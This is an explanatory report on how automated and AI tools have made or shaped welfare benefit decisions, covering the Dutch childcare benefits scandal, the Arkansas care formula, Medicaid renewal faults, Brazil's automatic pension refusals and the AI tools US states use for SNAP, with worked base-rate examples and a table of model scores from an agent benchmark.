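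The software included a self-learning algorithm, so it could change how it scored people without a programmer writing the change. A high score sent the case to an official for manual review, but the official could not see what had produced it. The cause could have been an odd invoice or the applicant's nationality, and the official had no way to know when to discount nationality. The high score alone gave the official reason to expect a fault and keep looking until one turned up.

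As soon as the model selected a family, its payments stopped. Officials then asked the parents for more evidence of their entitlement, but when parents asked what was wrong or missing, the authority often refused to tell them. Parents had to pay for childcare themselves while they tried to answer the allegation.

The Dutch tax authority was under pressure to find fraud and had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods. Amnesty argues that this encouraged it to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

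### Full repayment for a small fault

A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' share of the cost, was enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything a family had received and end its future benefits.

Suppose that childcare costs a low-income mother €12,000 a year. The benefit covers 96%, or €11,520, and she must pay the remaining €480 herself, but she pays only €400. The tax authority could demand back the entire €11,520, which is 144 times the €80 she failed to pay. A high-income family with the same bill and the same shortfall would have received only about €4,000, and would have to return that amount.

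An official could label a parent a fraudster for any error, however minor. If the parent had also received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to repay more than €3,000, the authority automatically added a further label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether it was true. The parent then lost the right to repay in instalments. The mother in the example exceeds both limits only because her income is low and her childcare is expensive. The thresholds involved no learning algorithm, but they replaced a judgment about intent in much the same way as unanswered questionnaires did in Michigan.

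Families lost homes and jobs, and some marriages broke down under the strain. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty describes the model as "a small but important" part of the scandal. The debts were large because the rule required full repayment, so a family that an official picked at random would have faced the same demand for €11,520. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's strict reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who appealed on that point had little chance.

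Officials also looked for fraud without the model. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticized the harsh treatment of 232 families who had all used the same childminding agency, which a fraud team suspected. The tax authority had stopped their benefits as a group.

The compensation rules point the same way. To recognize a parent as a victim of biased treatment, the government looks for five things, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament:

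- The authority stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- It demanded too wide a range of documents.
- It ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- It saw that information was missing and did not ask for it.
- It refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

None of the five criteria includes a risk score. A parent can meet all of them even if the model never selected that parent, so the compensation figures cannot show how many families the model selected, and nobody can reliably estimate what percentage of the harm it caused.

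The model strongly influenced who came under suspicion. Without it, the same officials applying the same law would still have ruined families over missing signatures, though perhaps a smaller share of those families would have been immigrants. With the model but a proportionate repayment rule, foreign parents would still have faced unfair checks and interrupted payments, but the mother in the example might have owed €80. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). A halt would address the unfair selection but not the disproportionate penalties.

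### Fines and compensation

The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over the blacklist. By comparison, the government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole compensation operation, according to parliamentary answers copied on berthub.eu.

At the end of 2025, the government finished assessing the more than 69,000 people who had applied for recognition as victims. Those it recognized received at least €30,000 each and €40,400 on average, according to a government letter published by the Dutch parliament. Some parents lost much more, and by 1 June 2026 over 20,000 had claimed compensation for additional damage. The Ministry of Finance expects about 26,000 to do so eventually and wants to pay them all by the end of 2027. The committee that originally handled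 these claims would have needed another 10 to 20 years.

The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The ministry rejects this. Part of the dispute concerns parents whose benefits the tax authority stopped, saying they had not answered its letters. Years later, mailing records can show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how a parent responded. The ministry could settle the matter only by reassessing every parent from the beginning, which it refuses to do. Reviewing a decision after it has taken effect depends on good records, so an agency that lets an AI agent handle cases should log what the agent sent, what came back, and the evidence behind each decision.

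### Why most flagged claimants can be innocent

Better software could have avoided some of the errors in Michigan and the Netherlands. But when the base rate of fraud (the share of all cases that are fraudulent) is low, even a good fraud detector will flag mostly honest people.

Suppose an agency screens 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its tool flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

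- Fraudulent claims flagged: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- Honest claims flagged: 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950
- Honest share of all flagged claims: 4,950 ÷ 5,850 = 85%

The tool wrongly flags only a small percentage of honest claims, but there are 99 times as many honest claims as fraudulent ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise the tool as 95% accurate, since it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 claims correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

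In general, if *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of fraud that the tool detects and *f* the share of honest claims that it wrongly flags, the honest share of flagged claims is

*f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same tool would produce 9,000 correct flags and 4,500 false ones, so a third of the flagged claimants would be innocent. If fraud stayed at 1% but the tool wrongly flagged only 1% of honest claims, just over half of those flagged would be innocent. To reduce that share to 5% without missing more fraud, the tool would have to flag no more than about 1 in 2,100 honest claims.

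The example's 85% matches the figure from Michigan's review of computer-made findings only by coincidence. MiDAS did not estimate probabilities, and many of its errors came from averaged wages and unanswered questionnaires. But the rarity of fraud mattered in Michigan too, because when few people cheat and many make mistakes or miss an email, a rule that treats all of them as cheats will be wrong most of the time.

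Another problem was that the Dutch model scored applications for inaccuracy, while officials were looking for fraud. Inaccurate applications are much more common than fraudulent ones. Suppose half the applications a model flags contain an inaccuracy, and 2% of those inaccuracies are deliberate. The model would be quite good at finding inaccuracies, but only 1 in 100 flagged parents would have committed fraud.

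Flags can still be useful. In the first example, an officer finds about 15 frauds in every 100 flagged claims, compared with one in every 100 claims opened at random. An agency with a limited number of investigators has good reason to want such a tool, provided that it has the resources to investigate the flagged claims. At three hours each, checking all 5,850 would take 17,550 hours, or 19.5 hours for every fraud found. An agency that skips the investigations saves those hours and also collects penalties from innocent people, and both will count as successes in its accounts.

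### When a flag starts an inquiry and when it triggers a penalty

When a flag only starts an inquiry, the claimant's payments continue. The agency tells her what it doubts, looks for evidence on both sides, and closes the case if it finds none against her. If it does find some, an official still has to decide whether she made a mistake or lied.

In Michigan, the software sent flagged claimants a question. If they didn't answer, it treated that as proof of fraud, and a penalty followed. In the Netherlands, the harm began earlier because the authority stopped payments before it started an inquiry. Even if the suspension was temporary, recipients' rent and childcare bills still came due.

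A law against automatic fraud findings does not ensure that honest claimants get paid. Michigan had such a law by December 2022, when its unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations. State auditors found that the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site. Any honest claimants in those cases had received nothing, even though the computer had not found them guilty of fraud.

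A serious argument for stopping some payments early is that organized criminals claim benefits with stolen identities, and the money they take rarely comes back. The legal scholar Gilman notes that this kind of fraud has grown, although she argues that governments have aimed their response disproportionately at vulnerable people. Impostors may have claimed many of the payments that Michigan withheld during the pandemic. A short hold is therefore reasonable when the agency doubts the claimant's identity, as long as an official orders the hold and it has a deadline. When the agency doubts the wages of a known person, it can recover an overpayment later, so it has much less reason to stop the money.

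As with debts, an AI agent should be free to gather evidence, and it can also raise flags. It should not be able to suspend a payment, record a fraud finding or impose a penalty. If a claimant doesn't answer a question, the agent should tell an official that it went unanswered. The official needs to see the evidence and the reason for the flag, and must be able to reject the flag as easily as accept it. Under this arrangement, the 4,950 honest claimants in the example would each have to answer a question about a payslip or an address. Under Michigan's rules, any of them who missed the email could have owed five times the disputed amount.

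## Automatic refusals, reductions and terminations

Software cut or refused benefits in Arkansas, in more than half of the US states and in Brazil, without anyone accusing the claimants of fraud. Disabled people in Arkansas lost hours of care because a formula put them in a lower tier. American children lost health cover because a parent had not returned a form. In Brazil, an 11-year-old was refused a pension because the adult who applied had misunderstood a question. These decisions look routine, so usually nobody investigates them before they take effect.

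### Home care hours in Arkansas

Medicaid, the US health cover programme for people on low incomes, also pays for attendants who help disabled and frail elderly people bathe and dress at home. For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of this help each person got, commonly up to 56 a week, according to Midpage's *Arkansas Department of Human Services* (2017), a summary of the later litigation.

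In January 2016 the state gave the decision to an algorithm. An assessor recorded the person's needs in a tool called ArPath, and a method called Resource Utilization Groups used the answers to place the person in a tier with a fixed number of weekly hours. Nurses could no longer add hours for a need that the questions missed. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, had approved the state's new home-care scheme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool.

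Recipients who sued said the switch had cut their hours of care by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. At that rate, someone with eight hours of care a day would keep about four and a half and might have nobody to help her to the toilet in the evening.

The dispute began with individual appeals. A hearing officer reversed the cut to one man's hours, and he and six others sued in January 2017, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the state from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours, and the state supreme court upheld his order. Other recipients were not protected until May 2018, when Griffen banned the algorithm across the scheme, which served about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018).

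Griffen's reason was that the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the algorithm. He did not rule on whether it measured need correctly, so the state could bring back the same formula by adopting it properly. Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that the state tried this within days through an emergency rule, and that Griffen held the department in contempt. The state supreme court later overturned the contempt finding. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department had presented no evidence to justify an emergency rule, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*.

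De Liban, who represented the recipients, found that the state's staff could not explain the algorithm. Nurses recorded answers, software turned them into a tier, and the tier fixed the hours. No employee needed to know why a particular answer moved someone to a lower tier, which probably contributed to the problem. A nurse who sets the hours herself needs a reason for her decision, though it might be a poor one.

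Two nurses may also give the same person different hours, which is a fair objection to the old system. CMS told Arkansas that the state could not go back to that system and that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. As a compromise, the tool could have proposed hours and a nurse could have changed them with written reasons. It is unclear whether CMS would have accepted that. Kemp noted that the department had not indicated that it had asked CMS about any other method.

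Arkansas later used a different assessment tool, and another lawsuit followed. One plaintiff, Elder, had received care since 2015. In March 2019 the state gave her ten days' warning that it would end, then ended it on the day her appeal letter arrived, according to KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*. The plaintiffs argued that federal rules required care to continue during an appeal. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023) reports that the state settled in 2023 for $460,000 and promised changes. A better formula would not have helped Elder if the state ended her care before anyone could check the result.

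### Medicaid renewals that tested the whole household

During the pandemic, states kept most people on Medicaid without requiring them to renew. Terminations resumed in spring 2023. At renewal, a state must first check whether the data it already has, such as wage records, shows that a person still qualifies. If it does, coverage continues and the person does not have to do anything. If not, the state sends a form asking for more information. When someone loses coverage because the state did not receive the form, officials call it a procedural termination, since the state has not found the person ineligible.

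Healthcare Finance News reported that at least 7.1 million people had lost Medicaid by 20 September 2023, based on data covering 48 states and Washington, D.C. This interim total includes both people whom states had found ineligible and people whose coverage ended for procedural reasons.

Federal rules require states to check each household member's eligibility separately, because children can usually qualify at higher incomes than their parents. Many states' systems checked the household as a unit instead. CMS's *Ensuring Compliance with Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements* (2023) explains that this error most often affected children who lived with an adult on Medicaid.

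Suppose a state covers adults with incomes up to 133% of the federal poverty level and children up to 200% (an invented limit). A mother and son have an income of 150%. Wage records already prove that the son qualifies, but the system cannot renew the mother's coverage, so it sends the household a form. She knows that she now earns too much for Medicaid and throws the form away. Her son loses his coverage too, even though he still qualifies.

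CMS warned the states about the fault on 30 August 2023 and told those that had it to pause procedural terminations for the people affected and restore their cover retroactively, according to the American Medical Association's *State Advocacy Update* (2023). By 21 September, 29 states and Washington, D.C. had reported the fault. CMS (2023) announced that nearly 500,000 children and other people would regain cover, an early estimate made before states had finished restoring it. A CMS official said repairs might take several months, according to Kozminski's *29 States, D.C. Violate Medicaid Renewal Requirements* (2023).

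The federal count also left out Texas, which had ended coverage for 500,000 to 750,000 children, some of whom may no longer have qualified. Texas said it tested people individually, but Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto Renewal* (2023) describes a more significant problem in the state, where automatic renewals were barely happening. A state that hardly uses its own data makes nearly every family depend on a form, so switching off automatic renewal would have been a bad way to fix the household fault.

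### Automatic refusals in Brazil

Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS) takes claims for pensions, maternity pay and other benefits through an app and website called Meu INSS. Claimants answer questions and can upload documents. Software checks the claim against government records, mainly a national register of jobs and contributions. It then looks for a matching "scenario", a combination of answers and data for which INSS has chosen an action in advance. The software may grant the benefit, ask for a document, refuse the claim or leave it to staff. A separate tool uses machine learning to find groups of similar claims that INSS could automate.

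*Balancing efficiency and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024) reports that the share of applications decided automatically rose from 2% in January 2021 to 45% in December 2022. Brazil's federal comptroller (CGU) found that most of the growth in automatic decisions came from refusals. Its *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023) counted 204,275 automatic refusals in 2021 and 869,558 in 2022. The software refused 41% of the claims it decided in 2021 and 65% in 2022, while the share that staff refused fell from 53% to 50%. Part of this shift may be harmless, since INSS may have started sending the software claims that staff would have refused anyway.

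Maternity pay is for women who stop work during their leave. From August 2022, under one new scenario, the software refused any woman who answered "no" when asked whether she had stopped. The comptroller's auditors thought that women could take the question to mean leaving their job for good. Refusals for this reason rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, and 51,883 of the 2022 refusals were automatic. Staff had rarely refused anyone for this reason, perhaps because they would have had to establish that the woman was still working.

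INSS's auditors later examined a sample of refusals from the first half of 2025. In that period the software decided 543,419 claims for six types of benefit and refused 280,231 of them, or 52%, according to INSS's *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026). Of 261 refused claims in the main sample, 110 had failed because of answers that conflicted with the claimant's documents or official records.

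Some of the conflicts were obvious. An adult applying on behalf of an 11-year-old whose parent had died answered the questions about themselves, and the software refused the child as a son or daughter over 21. Another applicant stated that a one-year-old was legally emancipated. People claiming as a dead worker's partner sometimes said they had no proof of the relationship and then uploaded the proof. Rest of World's *Brazil's AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025) reports that the app uses computer vision to scan documents. The auditors found that the refusal routine did not examine the uploaded files, yet some refusal letters told claimants that their documents did not prove the relationship.

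The form for a special pension for children with congenital Zika syndrome was even worse. It included the question "Optou pelo B60?" ("Did you opt for B60?") with no explanation that B60 was INSS's code for the pension itself. In a sample of 36 refused claims, 24 applicants had answered no. The software refused 541 of the 563 claims it decided for this pension, and the files in the sample contained no reason for refusal. INSS had not included the benefit in its rules on automation.

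The 110 refusals do not give a rate of wrongful denial. One woman in the sample had wrongly said that she was still working, but she did not qualify for maternity pay for another reason. Only 15 of the 261 claimants had won a reversal through a new application by the time of the audit, and staff made all of those reversals.

### Rural and informal workers

Software that relies on official records works best for people with one registered job at a time. Farm workers often have to declare their own years of work, which INSS then checks against government databases. If it finds no match, its rules require the claim to go to staff, who can ask for other proof. The auditors found nine rural claims that the software had refused without checking the databases or referring the claim to staff.

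One of these claimants had declared farm work from January 2005 to June 2025. The software accepted the years from 2010 to 2021, left the first five unresolved and refused the pension. The accepted and unresolved periods together came to more than 16 years, which would have been enough to qualify. INSS never asked the claimant for proof of the missing years, though the claimant might not have been able to provide it.

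Josélia de Brito, a former sugarcane worker who cannot read, had her daughter file her retirement claim in February 2025. The system instantly refused the claim because it misidentified her as a man. A contact at the farm workers' confederation took the case to INSS directors, and she got her pension in March. Claimants without such a contact waited an average of 278 days for an answer to an appeal, according to Rest of World. The app could have helped de Brito, since INSS's nearest office was a four-hour bus ride from her home.

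The records also contain errors. Nicolás and Sampaio note that an earlier audit found more than 24 million incomplete, invalid or inconsistent entries for individuals. They argue that these errors burden low-income workers most, because such workers tend to have many employers over their lives and so more chances for someone to record a job wrongly.

In June 2026 Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, addressed a related fault in the software, which ignores doubtful records when it grants a benefit and so can pay too little. The court gave INSS up to 180 days to start paying the undisputed amount while telling claimants which unresolved records might raise it, according to Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026). If the period runs from the date of the ruling, it ends on 7 December 2026. Claimants whom the software refuses need the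 same notice even more, but the order, as Grupo JML summarizes it, covers only benefits that INSS grants.

### How the errors came to light

| Fault | What brought it to light or ended it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas care formula | Appeals and lawsuits by recipients | 28 months before the court's ban, after which the state tried to bring it back |
| Medicaid household test | Federal warning to all states | About 5 months after terminations resumed, plus time for repairs |
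| Brazilian disability claims refused over declared work | New government rule | About 18 months |
| Brazilian maternity question | Two audits | At least 34 months |

The Medicaid fault led to the fastest remedy for everyone affected because CMS could order every state to check its system and pause terminations. In Arkansas, a successful appeal restored one man's hours but left the formula in place for everyone else.

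The third fault in the table affected people who claimed disability assistance and had declared paid work, even informal work, in a separate welfare register. INSS recorded 120,220 automatic refusals in 2022 under the heading that included these cases. On 30 December the government said that such a declaration was not enough by itself to refuse a claim. In January 2023 INSS recorded only 28 automatic refusals under that heading. The software was updated almost immediately after the government decided to change the rule, but people it had already refused had to appeal, sue or rejoin the queue.

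The maternity problem lasted longer even though INSS's own figures showed it. Refusals on that ground rose from 1.2% of all maternity refusals in January 2022 to 21.7% in October. INSS had reworded the question by 2025, but a "no" still led to refusal without a check against the employment register. The CGU auditors found only two permanent civil servants working directly on automatic decisions. INSS's main performance measure was how many decisions were automatic, whether or not they were correct. A simple alarm on the number of refusals for each reason could have stopped the problem within weeks.

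Appeals would have been a weak warning of mistakes. Based on the comptroller's figures, about 5.8% of automatic refusals in 2022 led to an appeal, compared with 7.2% of refusals by staff. The lower rate might mean that the software made fewer mistakes, or that the claimants it refused did not understand what had gone wrong. Many people apply again instead of appealing. In INSS's later sample, 78 of the 261 claimants did so, one of them ten times.

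### What a missing answer can prove

Silence is some evidence that a person no longer qualifies, because people who have found work or moved away have less reason to reply, but it is usually weak evidence. Suppose 10,000 people are due for renewal and 9,000 still qualify. If 20% of the eligible people and 50% of the ineligible people fail to reply, the agency will hear nothing from 1,800 eligible people and 500 ineligible ones. If it ended every unanswered case, 78% of the people it cut off would still qualify, even though ineligible people were two and a half times as likely not to reply.

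When someone already receives a benefit, the agency also has its own earlier decision that she qualified. A new claimant has no such decision, and the agency cannot pay her without evidence of the basic facts. It can still keep her claim open, tell her exactly what is missing and look for the information elsewhere.

INSS's general rules follow this approach. If a document does not arrive by the deadline, staff should decide the claim if they have enough information. If they do not, they can close it after 75 days. For disability and old-age assistance, however, the software could refuse claims 35 days after the last request and cancel any medical or social assessment the claimant had booked but not yet attended. It refused 47,499 disability claims for missing documents in 2022. Some of those claimants may have lost the appointment that would have proved their disability.

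An unreadable file is even weaker evidence of whether a person is entitled to a benefit. It may be a blurred photograph, or the agency's software may not support the format. An AI agent that cannot read a payslip should record that the file was unreadable, ask for another copy and show the original to a caseworker. If it records "no proof of income", the caseworker may never realize that the claimant sent any.

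Agents could prevent many of the Brazilian errors without having the power to refuse claims. A language model can recognize that a one-year-old is unlikely to be emancipated, or that someone who says she has no proof has uploaded a marriage record, and prompt the claimant to clarify.

An agency cannot keep paying forever if nobody answers. After several attempts to reach the household through different channels, an official may reasonably end a benefit, following the notice and hearing rules. The official should first check whether the messages arrived, what is in the agency's own data, and whether someone else in the household still qualifies.

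### Why agencies decide automatically

A new applicant receives no money whether the agency has refused her claim or has not opened it. TCU (2023) described chronic delays in INSS's decisions, which held back people's benefits. Automation can shorten the wait. INSS has used it to grant some death pensions within 12 hours to families whose records were up to date.

Staff also make mistakes. The TCU found that 13.2% of the staff refusals it reviewed from 2023 were wrong, compared with 10.94% of automatic refusals from January to May 2024, according to a Folhapress report carried by Anota Manaus. Imenes (2025), in *No INSS, 24,14% de indeferimentos são indevidos*, adds the two percentages, but the sum is meaningless because they describe different groups. The comparison does not show that the software is better, because staff get the harder claims and the periods differ. The review also left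 out disability and social assistance benefits. Still, replacing every automatic refusal with a hurried decision by an official might not reduce mistakes. Many INSS staff told the auditors that managers valued output much more than quality.

Requiring a person to make every refusal would mean hiring more staff or making other claimants wait longer. INSS staff made about 4.08 million decisions in 2022 on the benefits that the comptroller studied, and adding the 869,558 automatic refusals would have raised that workload by 21%.

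However, most of the gain in speed for claimants comes from automatic grants, and an agency can keep those while sending refusals to officials. A quick refusal does not shorten the queue if the claimant reapplies or appeals, as some do. Grupo JML reports that by 2026 the TCU still considered INSS's aims of shorter queues and faster decisions only partly met.

Refusals also differ in how long officials would need to check them. For two kinds of retirement pension, INSS's software counts every period of work that the claimant has declared or that appears in the register, including doubtful ones, and refuses the claim only if the total is still too low. The comptroller's auditors thought this reasoning sound, though they warned that an immediate refusal could prevent staff from correcting the claimant's record. The rule accounted for 241,586 refusals in 2022, or 28% of automatic refusals. At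 one minute each, confirming them would take about 4,000 hours, or roughly two and a half full-time jobs. The 51,883 maternity refusals would take longer per case, because someone would have to ask each woman what she had meant by "no".

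## What AI does in benefit agencies in 2026 and how accurate it is

INSS's software in Brazil refused claims by itself. The AI tools US states are buying for SNAP only look for mistakes in cases that staff handle, and the states say staff still make every decision. The published results include the amount of money the tools have found but no error rates.

### Tools that check SNAP cases

Michigan's Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before staff approve a case. In three months it carried out 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in possible payment errors, according to Rebecca Plevin's investigation for Proof News, which Blake summarizes in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA wrongly flags a case.

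The average SNAP household in Michigan received $335 a month in fiscal 2024, and the state's payment error rate was 9.53% (State of Michigan, 2025). If MiCARA's cases were typical, they involved about $5.9 million in monthly benefits and $560,000 in errors. The $150,000 it flagged would be only about a quarter of those errors, even if every flag was right and the $150,000 is a monthly sum. The comparison is rough, because the auditors who measure the error rate interview households again and can discover income that isn't in the file.

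David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March that the tool would scan "every single case" and target those "most likely for fraud". States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the tool runs on Google's Vertex AI. Like the Dutch model, such a tool can find inaccuracies but not fraud.

Nevada has spent about $1 million on software from SAS, an analytics company. Each month the software scores SNAP cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and staff choose which ones to open. In the first two months they found $130,000 in monthly overpayments. SAS gives no figure for underpayments, which also count towards the error rate. Nevada told reporters that the tool has not led to wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same software for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully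 running by early 2027.

MiCARA checks a case before any money goes out, so the household has nothing to repay if the case is corrected. But Nevada's scores cover benefits that people already receive, so a confirmed overpayment can become a debt.

Florida might give AI a larger role. Its legislature set aside $4 million for a vendor that would apply machine learning to eligibility decisions and bring the state's error rate below 6%. The five-sentence instructions don't specify whether the AI would only flag cases or also decide them, as Garcia points out in *Florida may hire an AI vendor*. The agency had requested nearly $50 million to upgrade the state's aging eligibility system, but legislators cut funding for the upgrade. Democratic members of Congress questioned the AI plan in August, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026).

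The SNAP Policy Navigator does the least on its own. Code for America, a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, and the AI company Anthropic announced it in May 2026. The tool is built on Anthropic's Claude. A caseworker can ask it how a change in income would affect a client's benefits, and it answers in plain language with sources and suggested next steps. According to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026), it gives the caseworker "clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility". Unlike a risk score, its answer cites a rule that the caseworker can open and check. Code for America (2026) plans further tools to review eligibility documents and draft letters to claimants. Mistakes in those could be harder to notice, since a caseworker who relies on a summary of a payslip may never open the payslip itself.

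Other states are automating smaller steps. Axios reports that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information for unemployment claims. The Washington Examiner's *Maryland looks to AI as SNAP rules tighten* describes a plan to use AI to help check whether people meet work requirements.

### What "staff decide" leaves unanswered

Apart from Florida's unsettled plan, none of the SNAP tools can refuse a claim or stop a payment, according to the states. Michigan's spokesperson, Erin Stover, told Proof News that the eligibility specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision". These tools have very little autonomy, but they still influence which families are asked extra questions and which details reviewers doubt.

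The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, wrote to the state that AI seemed to play a significant role in decisions and that "how significant remains murky". It requested records on how the tool works, how staff use it and when it has produced false or fabricated output. It also asked whether the state had followed federal guidelines on disclosing the effects of such technology before adopting it. Michigan tells applicants that it may verify their information through data matching and review. Most people would not expect from this notice that an AI tool would read their file.

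The group is also concerned about financial incentives. In Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), the group objects to AI in benefit decisions "particularly where there's incentives to deny the benefits in error".

### How refusing eligible families can lower the error rate

The federal government now pays for all SNAP benefits, but from October 2027 states with high error rates will have to pay a share. A state with an error rate between 6% and 8% will pay 5% of the cost, a state between 8% and 10% will pay 10%, and a state above 10% will pay 15%. Missouri, at 8.7%, could owe about $150 million a year, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). Nine states were below 6% in fiscal 2025 and will owe nothing at first. States with rates of 13.34% or more get at least an extra year before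 they have to pay. A Senate committee has approved a farm bill that would delay the charges, but the bill is not yet law.

States also began paying 75% of SNAP's administrative costs in October 2026, up from 50%. For a caseworker who costs $60,000 a year, the state's share rose from $30,000 to $45,000, so software looks cheap compared with hiring the extra people states now need to check cases.

A state can lower its error rate by paying people correctly or by turning away people whose payments are hard to get right. Suppose it pays 1,000 eligible households $300 a month each. In 150 of them, someone works irregular shifts or several jobs, and their payments are wrong by an average of $120, or $18,000 in total. Errors among the other 850 add up to $9,000, so the state's error rate is 9% of the $300,000 it pays. If it turned away the 150 households, the rate would fall to about 3.5%, even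 though they were all eligible.

- Error rate: ($18,000 + $9,000) ÷ $300,000 = 9%

The state then demands more documents from the 150 households and refuses 100 of them for missing the deadline, although all 100 still qualify.

- New error rate: ($6,000 + $9,000) ÷ $270,000 = 5.6%

The state would have owed a tenth of its benefit costs, or $30,000 a month, at a 9% payment error rate, but it owes nothing at 5.6%. It has not corrected any payments, and the 100 families it refused have lost about $30,000 a month in food aid. Those refusals would count in the separate measure of case and procedural errors, but that measure doesn't affect the state's share of costs.

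This result can happen without anyone intending it. A tool that flags likely errors will tend to pick out the 150 households with complicated incomes. A caseworker then asks for another payslip, and a parent who works nights sends it too late.

Measured in dollars, most errors are overpayments. In Michigan, they made up 8.03 percentage points of the 9.53% error rate in fiscal 2024, or 84% of the total. A tool tuned to find as many error dollars as possible will therefore mostly find reasons to reduce benefits, even if it is perfectly accurate. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) argues that welfare systems drift towards control because agencies can easily count savings and violations within a budget year, while the harm they prevented is much harder to show. The figures from Michigan and Nevada fit this argument, since both are sums of money found.

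SNAP enrolment fell by more than 13% in 12 months, far faster than the government had estimated, according to PBS News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026). New work requirements took effect in the same period, so the decline is not evidence that AI tools or the pressure on error rates pushed eligible people out, though it does make such an effect harder to see. Amanda Renteria, head of Code for America, told Axios that states should try AI tools in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. Comparing those counties with similar ones that don't have the tools would help separate the tools' effect from that of the work requirements.

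### A cost estimate that assumes accurate AI

The best argument for these tools so far comes from a simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026). In it, an experienced employee checks a caseworker's benefit calculation before the state pays. The employee can review cases in order of risk score, check discrepancies flagged by an AI tool, or do both.

The simulation used federal audit data for fiscal 2024, in which 26 states and Washington, D.C. started at or above the 6% threshold. Combining AI flags with risk scores brought 26 of these 27 jurisdictions below it. Risk scores alone brought 25 below it, at about seven times the review cost in the median jurisdiction, and AI flags alone brought 19 below it.

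However, the AI tool in the simulation is hypothetical. The simulation assumes that it flags 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags are right. A reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors among them, so the process fixes 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of visible errors. Without a flag, the reviewer is assumed to need ten minutes for each part of the file and to have a 50% chance of success. Part of the cost advantage therefore follows from these assumptions. Chohlas-Wood varied them one at a time, and the combined method still cost less than risk scores alone in most jurisdictions where both worked. But the number of jurisdictions that AI flags alone could bring below 6% ranged from 14 to 27, depending on which kinds of error the AI could recognize. Under the main assumptions, it could not detect a job that the claimant never mentioned.

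Chohlas-Wood calls AI's real accuracy an open question and does not estimate wrongful denials. A state could answer much of this question by running its tool on files that its auditors have already re-examined, then publishing how many errors the tool missed and how many of its flags were false. The files would need to include refused applications for the test to cover wrongful denials.

### A test with difficult conversations

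Researchers at the University of Notre Dame have tested AI agents on a related task, matching people with local help such as food or housing support. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 3,971 services from Indiana's public directory and had a language model play the people seeking help. Each simulated user had a need and some limits, such as a county, a free day or the documents they could show. The agent had eight turns to question the user, search the directory and recommend the right service.

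In half of the 240 conversations, the user's first preference matched nothing, and the agent had to ask whether an alternative would do. In a fifth of them, the user gave contradictory information and clarified it only if the agent asked. The table shows how often each model chose exactly the right service or services.

| Model | All conversations | Clear, direct user | First preference unavailable | Self-contradicting user |
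|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 67.5% | 85.4% | 52.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 81.3% | 55.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61.7% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.5% | 81.3% | 45.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.1% | 83.3% | 45.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.1% | 72.9% | 35.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.4% | 56.3% | 30.0% | 22.9% |

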